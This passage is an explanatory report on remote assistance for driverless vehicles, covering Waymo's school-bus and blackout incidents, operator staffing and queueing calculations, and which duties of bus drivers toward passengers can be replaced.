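Passing the van may require a manoeuvre that the software does not normally allow. Majstorović and Diermeyer designed their system for this case. In its normal operational design domain, only ordinary road lanes count as drivable. The vehicle may use an expanded domain only when a human operator instructs and supervises it. The expanded domain adds bus driveways, parking areas, pavements and unpaved ground, and allows the vehicle to cross a solid line.

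When the vehicle cannot continue within its normal domain, it contacts the control centre and adds the obstacle to its map. It then searches the expanded domain for routes. Each segment of road has a cost

*c* = *w*₁ × *d* + *w*₂ / *p*

where *d* is the length of the segment, *p* is a preference value that designers assign to that kind of surface or exception, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how much length and preference count. The software refines the best few routes into paths that a car can physically follow. The operator sees each path together with the limits it would break, and the cheapest is highlighted in green. Once the operator has chosen, the vehicle checks the choice and drives the path, and it can still stop at any time and request help again.

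Suppose one route past the van crosses the solid line for 40 metres, with a preference of 1, and another uses the pavement for 50 metres, with a preference of 2. If *w*₁ is 1 and *w*₂ is 40, the total is 40 + 40 = 80 for the first route and 50 + 20 = 70 for the second. The software would recommend the pavement route because its total is lower, even though it is longer.

That example is plausible because, in their simulations, Majstorović and Diermeyer ranked the exceptions in the order listed above, which puts driving on a pavement ahead of crossing a solid line. This is the wrong way round in Britain, where drivers may cross the line to pass the van but may not normally use the pavement. The formula also adds together the preference values of two exceptions in the same segment, so the segment scores better than it would with only one. Designers can easily correct both problems, but an operator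 who sees only a green line on a screen might never learn of them.

Majstorović and Diermeyer also make the vehicle responsible for the driving task and safety, and the operator responsible for the legality of leaving the normal domain. This division is attractive because each is responsible for what it is supposed to do best. The operator can concentrate on whether an exception makes sense and leave the steering and braking to the automated driving system.

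But whether a manoeuvre is legal often depends on whether it is safe. Under the Highway Code, crossing the line to pass the van is lawful only if the road is clear, so an operator cannot take responsibility for legality without judging whether anything is coming the other way. The operator would also be responsible for an exception that the software had found, ranked and recommended. Since a vehicle cannot pay damages or stand trial, a company or a person must bear its share of the responsibility.

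May Mobility, which runs driverless vehicles in several American cities, already uses a similar arrangement commercially. It says its agents can suggest or approve choices that may take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", but that the ADS must validate every suggestion and the ADS, not the agent, implements driving decisions. These agents have much the same power as the operators in the research design, but the company does not describe them as responsible for whether what they approve is legal.

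### What the display suggests

People's decisions also depend on how the software describes the situation to them. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, studied this in remote monitoring, where a person watches several vehicles and decides only whether one of them needs help from a colleague. Their 24 participants did this in four 15-minute trials, with videos from three, five, seven and nine vehicles. The vehicles often stopped, for about 20 seconds on average. Some longer stops, averaging 51 seconds, were meant to prompt the participant to call for help, such as when a vehicle stayed where it was after a traffic light had turned green.

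Each video had a timer, a short message giving the reason for the stop, and a coloured border. Green meant the vehicle was moving. Amber appeared after it had been stationary for 10 seconds and meant the software had classified the stop as probably temporary. Red meant the vehicle might be unable to move again. In each trial, Bogg and Birrell left out the amber alert during one vehicle's last stop, expecting participants to miss more of the vehicles that needed help.

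Instead, participants intervened more often without the alert, both when a vehicle needed help (p = 0.004) and when it did not (p = 0.002). Bogg and Birrell suggest that people find an unexplained stop uncomfortable and prefer acting to waiting, and that the alert reassures them because the vehicle appears to be aware of its situation. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (r = 0.83). About 54% of unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, when participants could not tell how far the passengers had got.

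The text messages had a larger effect than the colours. Participants were supposed to exercise independent judgement, but they mostly agreed with the software. They intervened 92% of the time when a message requested help and held back 94% of the time when it did not.

In the experiment, the missing alert always came in a vehicle's final stop, so practice or tiredness may have contributed to the result. The participants were also playing a role, watching recorded videos with nobody actually waiting in the traffic behind. Even so, the result suggests that if the software mistakes the van for the end of a queue, and therefore shows an amber border and a message about congestion, the person watching will probably leave the vehicle alone.

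Bogg and Birrell recommend showing a confirming message when the vehicle is behaving as expected and no message when it is unsure. This should reduce unnecessary interventions, but the vehicle would also show the confirming message when it is confident but wrong.

### The school bus in Austin

A one-word answer to a single question determined what a Waymo car did in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 am, in clear daylight, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The street has two through lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central divider, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus in these circumstances.

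The empty Waymo car was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote assistants the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus in the lane to the right of the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

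In this case, the software did what the law required until the remote agent's incorrect answer changed its decision. If the software had sent no request, or if the agent had taken longer to reply, the car might have waited until the bus moved off.

NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No", but the question had weaknesses. It combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were active, so "No" could have meant that either was false. It also left out what the driverless vehicle would do in response to the answer. Asking "Is it safe and legal to drive past?" would have directed the agent's attention to the children and the stop arms. NTSB quotes the prompt but does not list the permitted answers, so it is unclear whether the agent could have replied "I can't tell".

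A wrong "yes" would have kept an empty car waiting for perhaps a minute, while a wrong "no" could have killed a child, yet a yes-or-no question gives both answers the same weight. Waymo told Senator Markey that it measures its agents on both speed and accuracy. This may encourage quick answers even when taking longer would do almost no harm.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture. Neither explanation seems likely. The agent worked in Michigan, and the agents without US licences are in the Philippines. A transmission delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have mattered, because the bus was standing still with its stop arms out.

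Five other passenger vehicles, presumably with drivers in them, also passed the bus. These drivers had the direct view that a remote agent lacks and still broke a rule that exists to protect children, so being on the street did not ensure good judgement. Some may not have noticed the signals, and others may have ignored them. The driver behind the Waymo car may have copied it. This does not show that a trained safety driver in the Waymo car would have made the same mistake, but it is a good reason not to compare remote assistants with an ideal driver.

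The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The agency has extended the investigation to another incident, on 25 March 2026, when a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus that had stopped for children, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

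### The recall

Waymo had already recalled its software because of school buses. NHTSA published the company's explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo programs its cars not to obstruct certain vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it changed how its software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing the bus, so they drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

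Drivers use discretion to settle this kind of conflict between two rules. Most would see at once that they should stay put when a school bus has its stop arm out, but the software gave priority to keeping out of the bus's way. Waymo knew of 12 police citations for this behaviour between September and November 2025. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November so that staying put for a school bus took precedence, and filed the recall in December.

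Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software to fix the problem. The district wanted Waymo to stop operating near schools when children were arriving and leaving. Waymo refused, saying its cars now dealt with school buses better than human drivers did.

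In the January incident, eight weeks after Waymo's update corrected the conflict between rules, the car waited for the bus until an agent told it, in effect, that there was no bus with active signals to wait for. The conflict between rules was therefore not the immediate cause. Giving a rule higher priority does not help if a wrong answer causes the software not to apply it. The recall report attributes the earlier incidents to software and does not mention remote assistance.

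On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta had documented another six. NHTSA has not released its own total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

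Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. NHTSA is still investigating what caused the later incidents. If many of them followed wrong answers from remote agents, Waymo may need to change the question it asks those agents as well as the driving software.

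### A red light in San Francisco

Waymo had an earlier warning that a remote mistake could take a car past a stop signal. In January 2024, one of its cars was waiting at a red light in San Francisco and moved off before the light changed. As it entered the junction, it detected a moped coming from the side and braked to a stop. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a halt in front of the car. The car did not touch the moped or the rider, and Waymo reported no injuries. Waymo's account appears in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6981* (2024), a copy of its crash report to NHTSA.

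Waymo's report does not explain why the car moved. Brad Templeton's *A serious Waymo incident turned out to be a mistake by a human* attributes what is probably the same incident to a remote person's wrong instruction. If so, the ADS did not reject the instruction to enter the junction on red, but it did detect the moped and stop before hitting it.

The car avoided the moped, but harm still resulted because the rider had to react to a car that should not have been there. People use traffic lights to predict what others will do, and someone with a green light should not have to rely on the other vehicle braking.

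### Which wrong answers the software can reject

All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned said their systems would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo says it designed its automated driving system to refuse unsafe paths and checks this in every software release. Nuro says its system is designed to override risky input. Zoox says its robotaxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances.

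An ADS can reject advice only if it has evidence against it, which depends on the error.

| The assistant's error | What the vehicle can check it against | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The path round the van runs into a cyclist | Cameras and lidar detect the cyclist | The ADS rejects or delays it |
| The gap in traffic has closed since the assistant looked | Live sensor data | The ADS waits |
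| The path is too tight for the vehicle | The vehicle's size and turning circle | The ADS rejects it |
| The assistant says a signal is off when it is on | A reading of the signal that was too uncertain to act on | The ADS may accept it |
| The assistant takes a queue for a parked van | The same images that confused the software | The ADS may accept it |
| Passing the van now will block an ambulance | Nothing, unless the software has recognised the ambulance | The ADS probably accepts it |

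A calculation shows why the ADS accepts some wrong answers even when it works as intended. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that a bus's signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. If the agent replies "No", the chance that the signals are active after all is

(0.6 × 0.01) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.99) ≈ 1.5%.

The ADS now has good reason to accept the agent's answer. If it had initially put the probability that the signals were active at 99.9%, the same answer would have lowered that probability only to about 91%. The ADS could then have rejected the answer, but it would have had little need to ask. The ability to reject advice works best for questions that the ADS could have answered by itself.

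Waymo says its cars sometimes ask for context even when they could confidently proceed. For those requests, the software's own assessment is a safeguard. In Austin, either the software was uncertain or it gave the agent's answer more weight than its own assessment of the bus. Its designers could reasonably have made it favour the agent's answer, because people are often better at recognising things.

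The ADS should also account for the consequences of a wrong answer. A 1.5% chance of driving past boarding children is far too high when the alternative is to wait a minute. The software could require a second agent to agree before it passes a possible school bus. If the two agents made mistakes independently, the chance in the example would fall to about 0.015%. In practice, both would look at the same video and answer the same badly worded question, so the improvement would be smaller.

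The software could also treat an answer as provisional. In Austin, the stop arms were still out as the car drove past, and it presumably had a better view of them then than when it sent the prompt. A car that kept checking could have stopped again and sent another request. Majstorović and Diermeyer's path-planning system allows the vehicle to do this at any point in the manoeuvre.

None of these safeguards helps when the assistant is too cautious. If an assistant wrongly says that the van is about to move, the vehicle waits behind it, and the ADS has no unsafe instruction to reject.

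## One operator and many vehicles

A driver on board has only one vehicle to think about. Remote supervision saves labour only if each operator serves several vehicles, which leaves less time to judge what to do when one of them breaks down.

Remote driving saves the least labour. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated a freight fleet in which 125 remote drivers replaced 250 truck drivers. A remote driver can drive only one truck at a time, but can switch to another when the first finishes its trip. Remote assistance could save far more labour, because the vehicles drive themselves between requests.

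### The fan-out estimate

Researchers who study how people control robots call the number of machines that one person can handle the fan-out. They estimate it from the neglect time *NT*, which is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and the interaction time *IT*, which is how long the person spends on it each time:

fan-out = *NT* / *IT* + 1

While one machine works alone, the person can serve *NT* / *IT* others. The 1 adds the first machine back in.

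If a vehicle drives for 10 minutes between requests and an assistant spends 30 seconds on each, the fan-out is 600 / 30 + 1 = 21 vehicles. If the assistant also needs 15 seconds to take in each new scene, the fan-out falls to about 14. In the 2004 off-road trials, operators took 29 seconds to understand a problem when the request indicated the cause and 162 seconds when it did not. Adding those times to the 30-second answer gives a fan-out of about 11 with the informative request and 4 with the uninformative one, so improving the requests can save as much labour as improving the vehicles.

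Published estimates of how many machines one person can supervise vary widely with the task. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) calculates that one person might supervise 18 to 66 vehicles if the vehicles needed supervision only when merging onto American highways and the merges followed one another without gaps or delays. *GURU* (2026) cites military field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but the workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. Fan-out, the number of machines a person can keep going, does not measure how well that person makes decisions.

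### When vehicles ask at the same time

Fan-out also assumes that each request arrives just as the assistant finishes the last one. Real requests sometimes overlap, and then vehicles wait. The table shows how long they wait, using assumed values rather than measurements. One assistant serves all the vehicles, each vehicle drives for an average of 10 minutes between requests, and each answer takes an average of 30 seconds. Both times vary randomly. Engineers use the same calculation for factory machines that share one repairer.

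| Vehicles | Share of time the assistant is busy | Average wait before the assistant looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 46% | 19 seconds |
| 21 | 87% | 1 minute 35 seconds |
| 30 | 99% | 4 minutes 38 seconds |

With 21 vehicles, the number the fan-out formula allows, a vehicle waits on average three times as long as the assistant takes to answer. If the assistant spends a minute on each request instead of 30 seconds, perhaps to rewind the video or look for an ambulance, the other vehicles wait longer for their turn, and the average wait rises to about 10 minutes.

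Companies can shorten these waits by pooling their assistants, so that whoever is free takes the next request. Pooling works well when requests are unrelated, because one city is usually quiet when another is busy, but it works badly when one event affects many vehicles at once. If all 21 vehicles send a request at the same moment, the last one waits 10 minutes for the assistant to look at it, and it would wait just as long if ten assistants shared 210 vehicles that all sent requests together.

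Daw (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, uses a queueing model in which requests for remote help arrive in large batches. The model gives the probability that requests exceed what the staff can handle, which a company can use to decide how many people to hire. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle were automated. If an emergency led 147,000 vehicles to request a remote driver at once, there would be nearly eight requests for each operator. Hiring enough operators for such an emergency would leave most of them idle the rest of the time.

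### Watching vehicles in Coventry

Researchers at Coventry University studied how many vehicles a person can watch without also having to help them. According to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), earlier estimates ranged from two to 12 vehicles, largely because most experiments combined watching with helping, and some kinds of help take much longer than others. As in Bogg and Birrell's follow-up on alerts, 24 people watched three to nine simulated vehicles and decided only whether one needed a colleague's help. The vehicles drove around a suburb modelled on Coventry. The researchers measured performance, perceived workload, situation awareness and the quality of decisions.

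Participants had the highest situation awareness with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage and often called for help that a vehicle did not need, so giving a remote operator fewer vehicles does not automatically improve their judgement.

Participants in *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor?* (Moran, 2025) took 13 seconds on average to respond. They were experienced drivers but had little experience of monitoring. A vehicle at 30 mph travels about 174 metres in 13 seconds. That response time is quick enough to help a vehicle stuck behind a van but far too slow to prevent a collision.

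Moran reports that one person can "safely monitor up to five" vehicles. Coventry University quotes Stewart Birrell, who directs its transport research centre, as saying more cautiously that five are "enough to keep operations efficient". The experiment found the number at which people monitored best, not a limit beyond which vehicles crash. Moran also writes that performance dropped considerably with nine vehicles, whereas the paper's abstract says that people could temporarily handle nine without significant degradation. The abstract is the more authoritative source, but a test with 24 people can easily miss a real decline.

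Nobody in the experiment had to stay alert through months of uneventful shifts, so human monitors would probably do worse in practice. Some companies still hope to assign many more vehicles to each operator. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review from the same university, notes that some commercial models have one remote operator supervising more than 30 vehicles. If those operators are supposed to notice trouble unprompted, the Coventry results give good reason to doubt the plan.

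### What Waymo's staffing figures mean

Waymo confirmed in a letter to Senator Markey, dated 17 February 2026, that it has about 70 agents on duty and more than 3,000 vehicles. The 70 include the Event Response Team, according to Waymo's public statement of the same day. The company withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, but these figures work out to about 43 vehicles per agent.

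That overstates the load, because some of the cars are always parked or charging. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour. Assuming they average 15 mph, about 1,600 are driving at a typical moment, or 23 for each agent on duty.

The number on duty is also much smaller than the number employed. Keeping one post filled day and night takes at least four people working 40-hour weeks, so 70 posts need around 300 employees. But a taxi that runs day and night also needs several drivers, so the number on duty is the right one for judging the company's labour savings.

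*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by 30 November 2026. Waymo told the senator that its cars were making fewer requests per mile as the software improved and that staffing would change accordingly, so dividing the November fleet by February's staffing would be misleading.

Waymo's figures of 23 or 43 vehicles and Coventry's five are for different jobs, so comparing them doesn't show that Waymo overloads its staff. The Coventry participants watched continuously but had no problems to solve, while Waymo's agents respond to requests for help rather than watching continuously. The number of vehicles a monitor can handle depends on human attention, while an assistant's limit depends on how often the vehicles request help and how long the answers take. If the software made half as many requests, an assistant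 could serve about twice as many vehicles, but a monitor could still watch only five to seven.

A company could employ both monitors and assistants. At five cars per monitor, Waymo would need about 320 monitors on duty for 1,600 moving cars, in addition to its 70 assistants. Someone could then notice the van without waiting for a request. This would take about a quarter as many people as putting a driver in every moving car.

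### The power failure in San Francisco

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In some cases, the software first sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe and appropriate to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller. Its cars keep driving while many other kinds of request are pending, but they waited at the junction for a response to this one.

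The timeline below combines Waymo's account with the city's, which appears in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights fail, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the damaged substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
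| About 3 pm | Waymo begins returning cars to depots because its own sites have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, but a stationary Waymo car blocks its way and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire engine's route, and is still on hold at 5:53 |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
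| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports of trouble than at any other time that day |

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The same car could be counted more than once, and Waymo says the total includes some ordinary traffic delays. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first withheld the number of stops from the commission. Waymo released the figure three weeks later.

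SFMTA found 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. These counts are probably low, since city staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

Emergency dispatchers also had to wait to reach Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were the people best able to tell Waymo which vehicle to help first, because they knew which cars were blocking ambulances and fire engines.

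### Why the requests piled up

Waymo blames a concentrated spike in requests. As a rough calculation, if every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, the requests would have kept about 10 agents busy when spread over the six hours before Waymo suspended its service. If the same requests had all come in the final hour, they would have occupied 58 of the 70 agents that Waymo later reported, who also had other cities to serve. Waymo's explanation is plausible if the requests bunched together, but a shortage of staff may not have been the only cause. Answers may have taken longer than usual, or only some agents may have had the right certification.

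Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates about another possible cause, a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. He has seen such systems at companies, and they can make delays spiral beyond what a lack of staff would cause. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival might clear a car to go while another Waymo car that should have gone first stands in front of it. According to SFCTA, Waymo has since created a kind of triage system, which fits Smith's suspicion but doesn't confirm it. Koopman, quoted in Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

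If each of the 829 cars had carried a driver, the drivers could have looked at the junctions and taken their turns to cross. Deciding when to cross a dark junction is not especially hard, and a remote assistant with a good camera view could probably do it well. But there were too few assistants to make that decision for so many cars at once. Testing one assistant with one vehicle would not reveal this kind of loss.

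Drivers could have edged aside for the ambulance, though they would not have prevented the traffic jam. The city would have been congested anyway without its traffic lights, and SFMTA concedes that it cannot separate the effects of the outage and the cars.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the commission that it now has an alarm for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo director, told city supervisors that in such cases the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

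One decision about a region thus replaces hundreds of decisions about junctions. This is a sensible change, since the cars already had the rule and the checks caused more trouble than they prevented. But one mistaken decision can now affect every car in the region. A regional decision also doesn't settle what a car should do at a junction where a police officer is directing traffic, as officers were that evening. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its whole fleet partly because, as Rivers reports, cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

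A company can also reduce the number of cars on the road. Zoox told Senator Markey that it tracks how busy its assistants are and will make fewer robotaxis available, call in more staff or move work to another centre if needed. Waymo suspended its service nearly an hour after requests surged. One of its managers told the supervisors that the company had waited so that passengers could reach their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood wanted a larger workforce that Waymo could expand in an emergency, but the company would not say when it would increase capacity.

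The outage was only partly novel, although Waymo called it a novel challenge. In June 2025, city dispatchers had already spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response, and they got one only after the mayor sent a text message. SFMTA wants California to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises to test them. Koopman goes further in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), arguing that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could damage the mobile network as well as the traffic lights, and adding more remote assistants would not solve that problem.

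### Other mass stoppages

Other fleets have since stopped for different reasons. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, operated by the Chinese company Baidu, froze on the roads of Wuhan. Some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Police suspected a system failure and reported no injuries, though Caixin Global (2026) mentions minor collisions. Some passengers were stuck inside for nearly two hours, according to local media reports cited by The Express Tribune (2026). If the failure also cut the cars off from their control room, extra remote staff would not have helped. A driver on board could have tried to steer to the side of the road.

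*Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes how Waymo cars ran out of charge in San Francisco's holiday gridlock on 4 July 2026. They blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). A driver could not have moved a car with a flat battery either, but would probably have noticed the charge falling and left the queue in time. A remote assistant who only answers requests would not foresee the problem, but someone managing the fleet might.

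Waymo handled a storm on 18 November 2026 more cautiously. It reduced its fleet beforehand and paused its Bay Area service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Withdrawing cars early limits how many can need help at once, but it leaves people without a ride in bad weather.

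The power failure is the only one of these cases in which a queue for human answers clearly caused cars to stop, but in all of them one event disabled many vehicles at once. Companies that staff for an average day will be short of people on the days when vehicles most need human judgement.

### Hurried judgement

An assistant may deal with cones in Phoenix and, seconds later, a van in San Francisco. After each switch, the assistant has to make sense of a new street and may carry over an assumption from the last one, such as that a van is making a delivery. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at roadworks, cites earlier research on how many extra operators a team needs when one vehicle takes up somebody's full attention. If an assistant who serves 20 vehicles has to talk to a police officer for five minutes, colleagues must cover the other 19.

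Time pressure probably does the least harm to narrow questions, such as whether a traffic light is dark, which an assistant can answer quickly. Discretion suffers more because it often involves looking beyond the question, which is the easiest step to skip when other vehicles are waiting. An assistant in a hurry may correctly answer that a van is parked without checking the camera that shows an ambulance. Managers can add to the pressure. Motional and Waymo both judge their agents partly by how long they take to resolve a request.

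Some evidence suggests that people cope well. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) reports a German test of a prototype control desk in which participants gained sufficient situation awareness and resolved problems quickly, even while doing a second task. This shows that a well-designed desk can offset some mental load, but a second task in a laboratory differs from a queue of stranded vehicles with passengers in them.

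Companies also try to limit fatigue. May Mobility's agents take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes they work, while Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Waymo lets tired agents log out at any time and reassigns their tasks automatically, but during a surge each agent who logs out lengthens the queue for everyone else.

The companies mainly reply that most requests are short and not urgent. Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests before an agent answers, and some requests are only to check whether a car is clean or occupied. If this is right, an agent can serve dozens of vehicles on an ordinary day without much strain, and many delays in the queue do not matter because the car has already moved on.

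The reply is reasonable for ordinary days, but outsiders cannot check it without the intervention figures that the companies withheld from Senator Markey's office (2026). It is also weaker for days when vehicles request help at the same time. The requests at the dark traffic lights were short, and few would have seemed urgent on their own, but they became urgent because the cars stopped in the road while they waited for answers.

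Sorting requests by urgency would help, but the software can rank them only by what it has recognised. A car waiting at a dark junction may send a routine request to cross while an ambulance is stuck behind it. A driver would see the ambulance's flashing lights in the mirror, but if the software has not recognised the ambulance, the request looks like any other in the queue.

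## Judgement about passengers when no staff are on board

Bus and taxi drivers use all four kinds of discretion with their passengers as well as on the road. A bus driver may accept a passenger who is 20p short of the fare, wait for someone running to the stop, ignore a burger that the conditions of carriage forbid, or check on a passenger who has slumped against the window.

When there is no driver, passenger support staff often make these decisions. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with its California regulator, the company's Rider Support agents typically answer passengers' calls within 60 seconds. They also contact passengers unprompted, for example when someone has not fastened a seat belt. They can speak through the car's speakers and look through cameras in the cabin.

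### Which decisions need someone on board

A company could turn some of these decisions into written rules. Others need a person who can see and talk to the passenger, or one who is physically there, and most need a mixture of these.

| Situation | What a written rule could settle | What a remote person could do | What takes someone on board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A passenger is short of the fare | How much to forgive, and how often | Hear the explanation and waive the rest | Removing someone who will neither pay nor leave |
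| Someone is running for the bus | How long to wait | Recognise the runner, if watching at the time | Nothing |
| A passenger is eating, or has left a bag in the aisle | Which breaches to ignore | Ask the passenger to stop | Moving the bag |
| A passenger seems to be asleep | When to call an ambulance | Call out and look for movement | Shaking the passenger and checking their breathing |
| A passenger has crutches | How long to wait before moving off | Ask whether they want help | Taking the crutches and offering an arm |

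Decisions about fares are the easiest to turn into a rule. A bus company could let anyone travel who is up to £1 short and collect the rest later. Robotaxi companies have largely removed the decision by having passengers book and pay through an app. But someone with a £10 note and a flat phone cannot book a car, and there is no driver to ask.

A rule for waiting is also easy to write when the passenger has booked. Waymo gives passengers extra time to settle a service animal or install a child seat, and someone struggling to reach the car can ask Rider Support to delay its departure. A person running for a rural bus can't ask the driverless bus to wait. Somebody, or some software, has to notice them in the few seconds before the doors close, and a remote supervisor looking after 20 other vehicles probably won't.

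A remote supervisor can overlook a minor breach by doing nothing, but stopping a serious one is much harder from a distance, because a passenger can ignore a voice from a speaker more easily than a driver who has stood up.

### The 66 duties of a driver

Knightley and Avis (2024), of TRL (formerly the Transport Research Laboratory), drew up a much longer list for the British government in *Automated Passenger Services*. It covers what drivers of buses, coaches and private hire vehicles (pre-booked taxis) do for passengers apart from driving. They took their first duties from job adverts for bus drivers and added others from research papers. They also held two group discussions and ten interviews with people from transport operators, accessibility organisations, manufacturers and government. Merging similar duties left 66, of which 25 involve noticing something and 41 involve doing something.

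The researchers then rated how feasible it would be to replace each duty in a vehicle with no driver or attendant.

| Rating | Duties | Meaning | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | 24 | Relatively easy to replace | Taking fares, answering questions, lowering a ramp |
| Yellow | 21 | Replaceable, but with problems to solve | Spotting people who want to board, explaining a refusal, deterring bad behaviour |
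| Orange | 15 | Challenging to replace | Waiving a fare, recognising a medical emergency, refusing entry, securing a wheelchair |
| Red | 6 | Impossible to replace at present | Preventing overcrowding, helping someone in and out with their mobility aids |

The other four red duties are checking that everyone is steady before moving off, making sure people get off at the stop they have paid for, recognising that a particular stop is unsafe, and noticing a fire, a fight or a lost child that means the vehicle should stop. Of the 21 red and orange duties, nine involve noticing something, six involve physical help and four involve enforcing rules.

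A driver's least noticeable duties are those that require interpretation. A driver has to tell a jogger from someone running for the bus, and a drunk passenger from one whose disability causes slurred speech and an unsteady walk. Programmers can prepare for many such situations but not all, so Knightley and Avis expect vehicles will sometimes need a human to interpret what is happening.

Judgement about fares is much harder to replace than the routine task of collecting them. Taking a fare is green, because card readers already do it, while negotiating or waiving one is orange. Knightley and Avis give the example of a driver who lets an apparently drunk passenger board without paying, because leaving them on the street could be dangerous. A remote agent with a camera and an intercom could make the same decision, but the vehicle would first have to connect the passenger to the agent instead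 of rejecting their card. Once on board, the passenger might fall, be sick or frighten other people, and the agent could do little to help.

The ratings are a rough guide. Knightley and Avis call them subjective and say they cover only technical feasibility, not cost, effectiveness or whether passengers would accept the replacement. The boundary between red and orange is also blurred. Knightley and Avis suggest cameras with image-recognition software for spotting both unsteady passengers, rated red, and medical emergencies, rated orange. A service may still be able to run without a duty rated red. They note, for example, that trains leave without anyone checking that every passenger is steady.

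### Feeling safe on an automated bus

A driver deters harassment and vandalism partly by being there. Knightley and Avis rate this duty yellow because companies could use conspicuous cameras, announcements or life-size pictures of attendants instead. They doubt these measures would keep working if passengers learned nothing happened to people who misbehaved.

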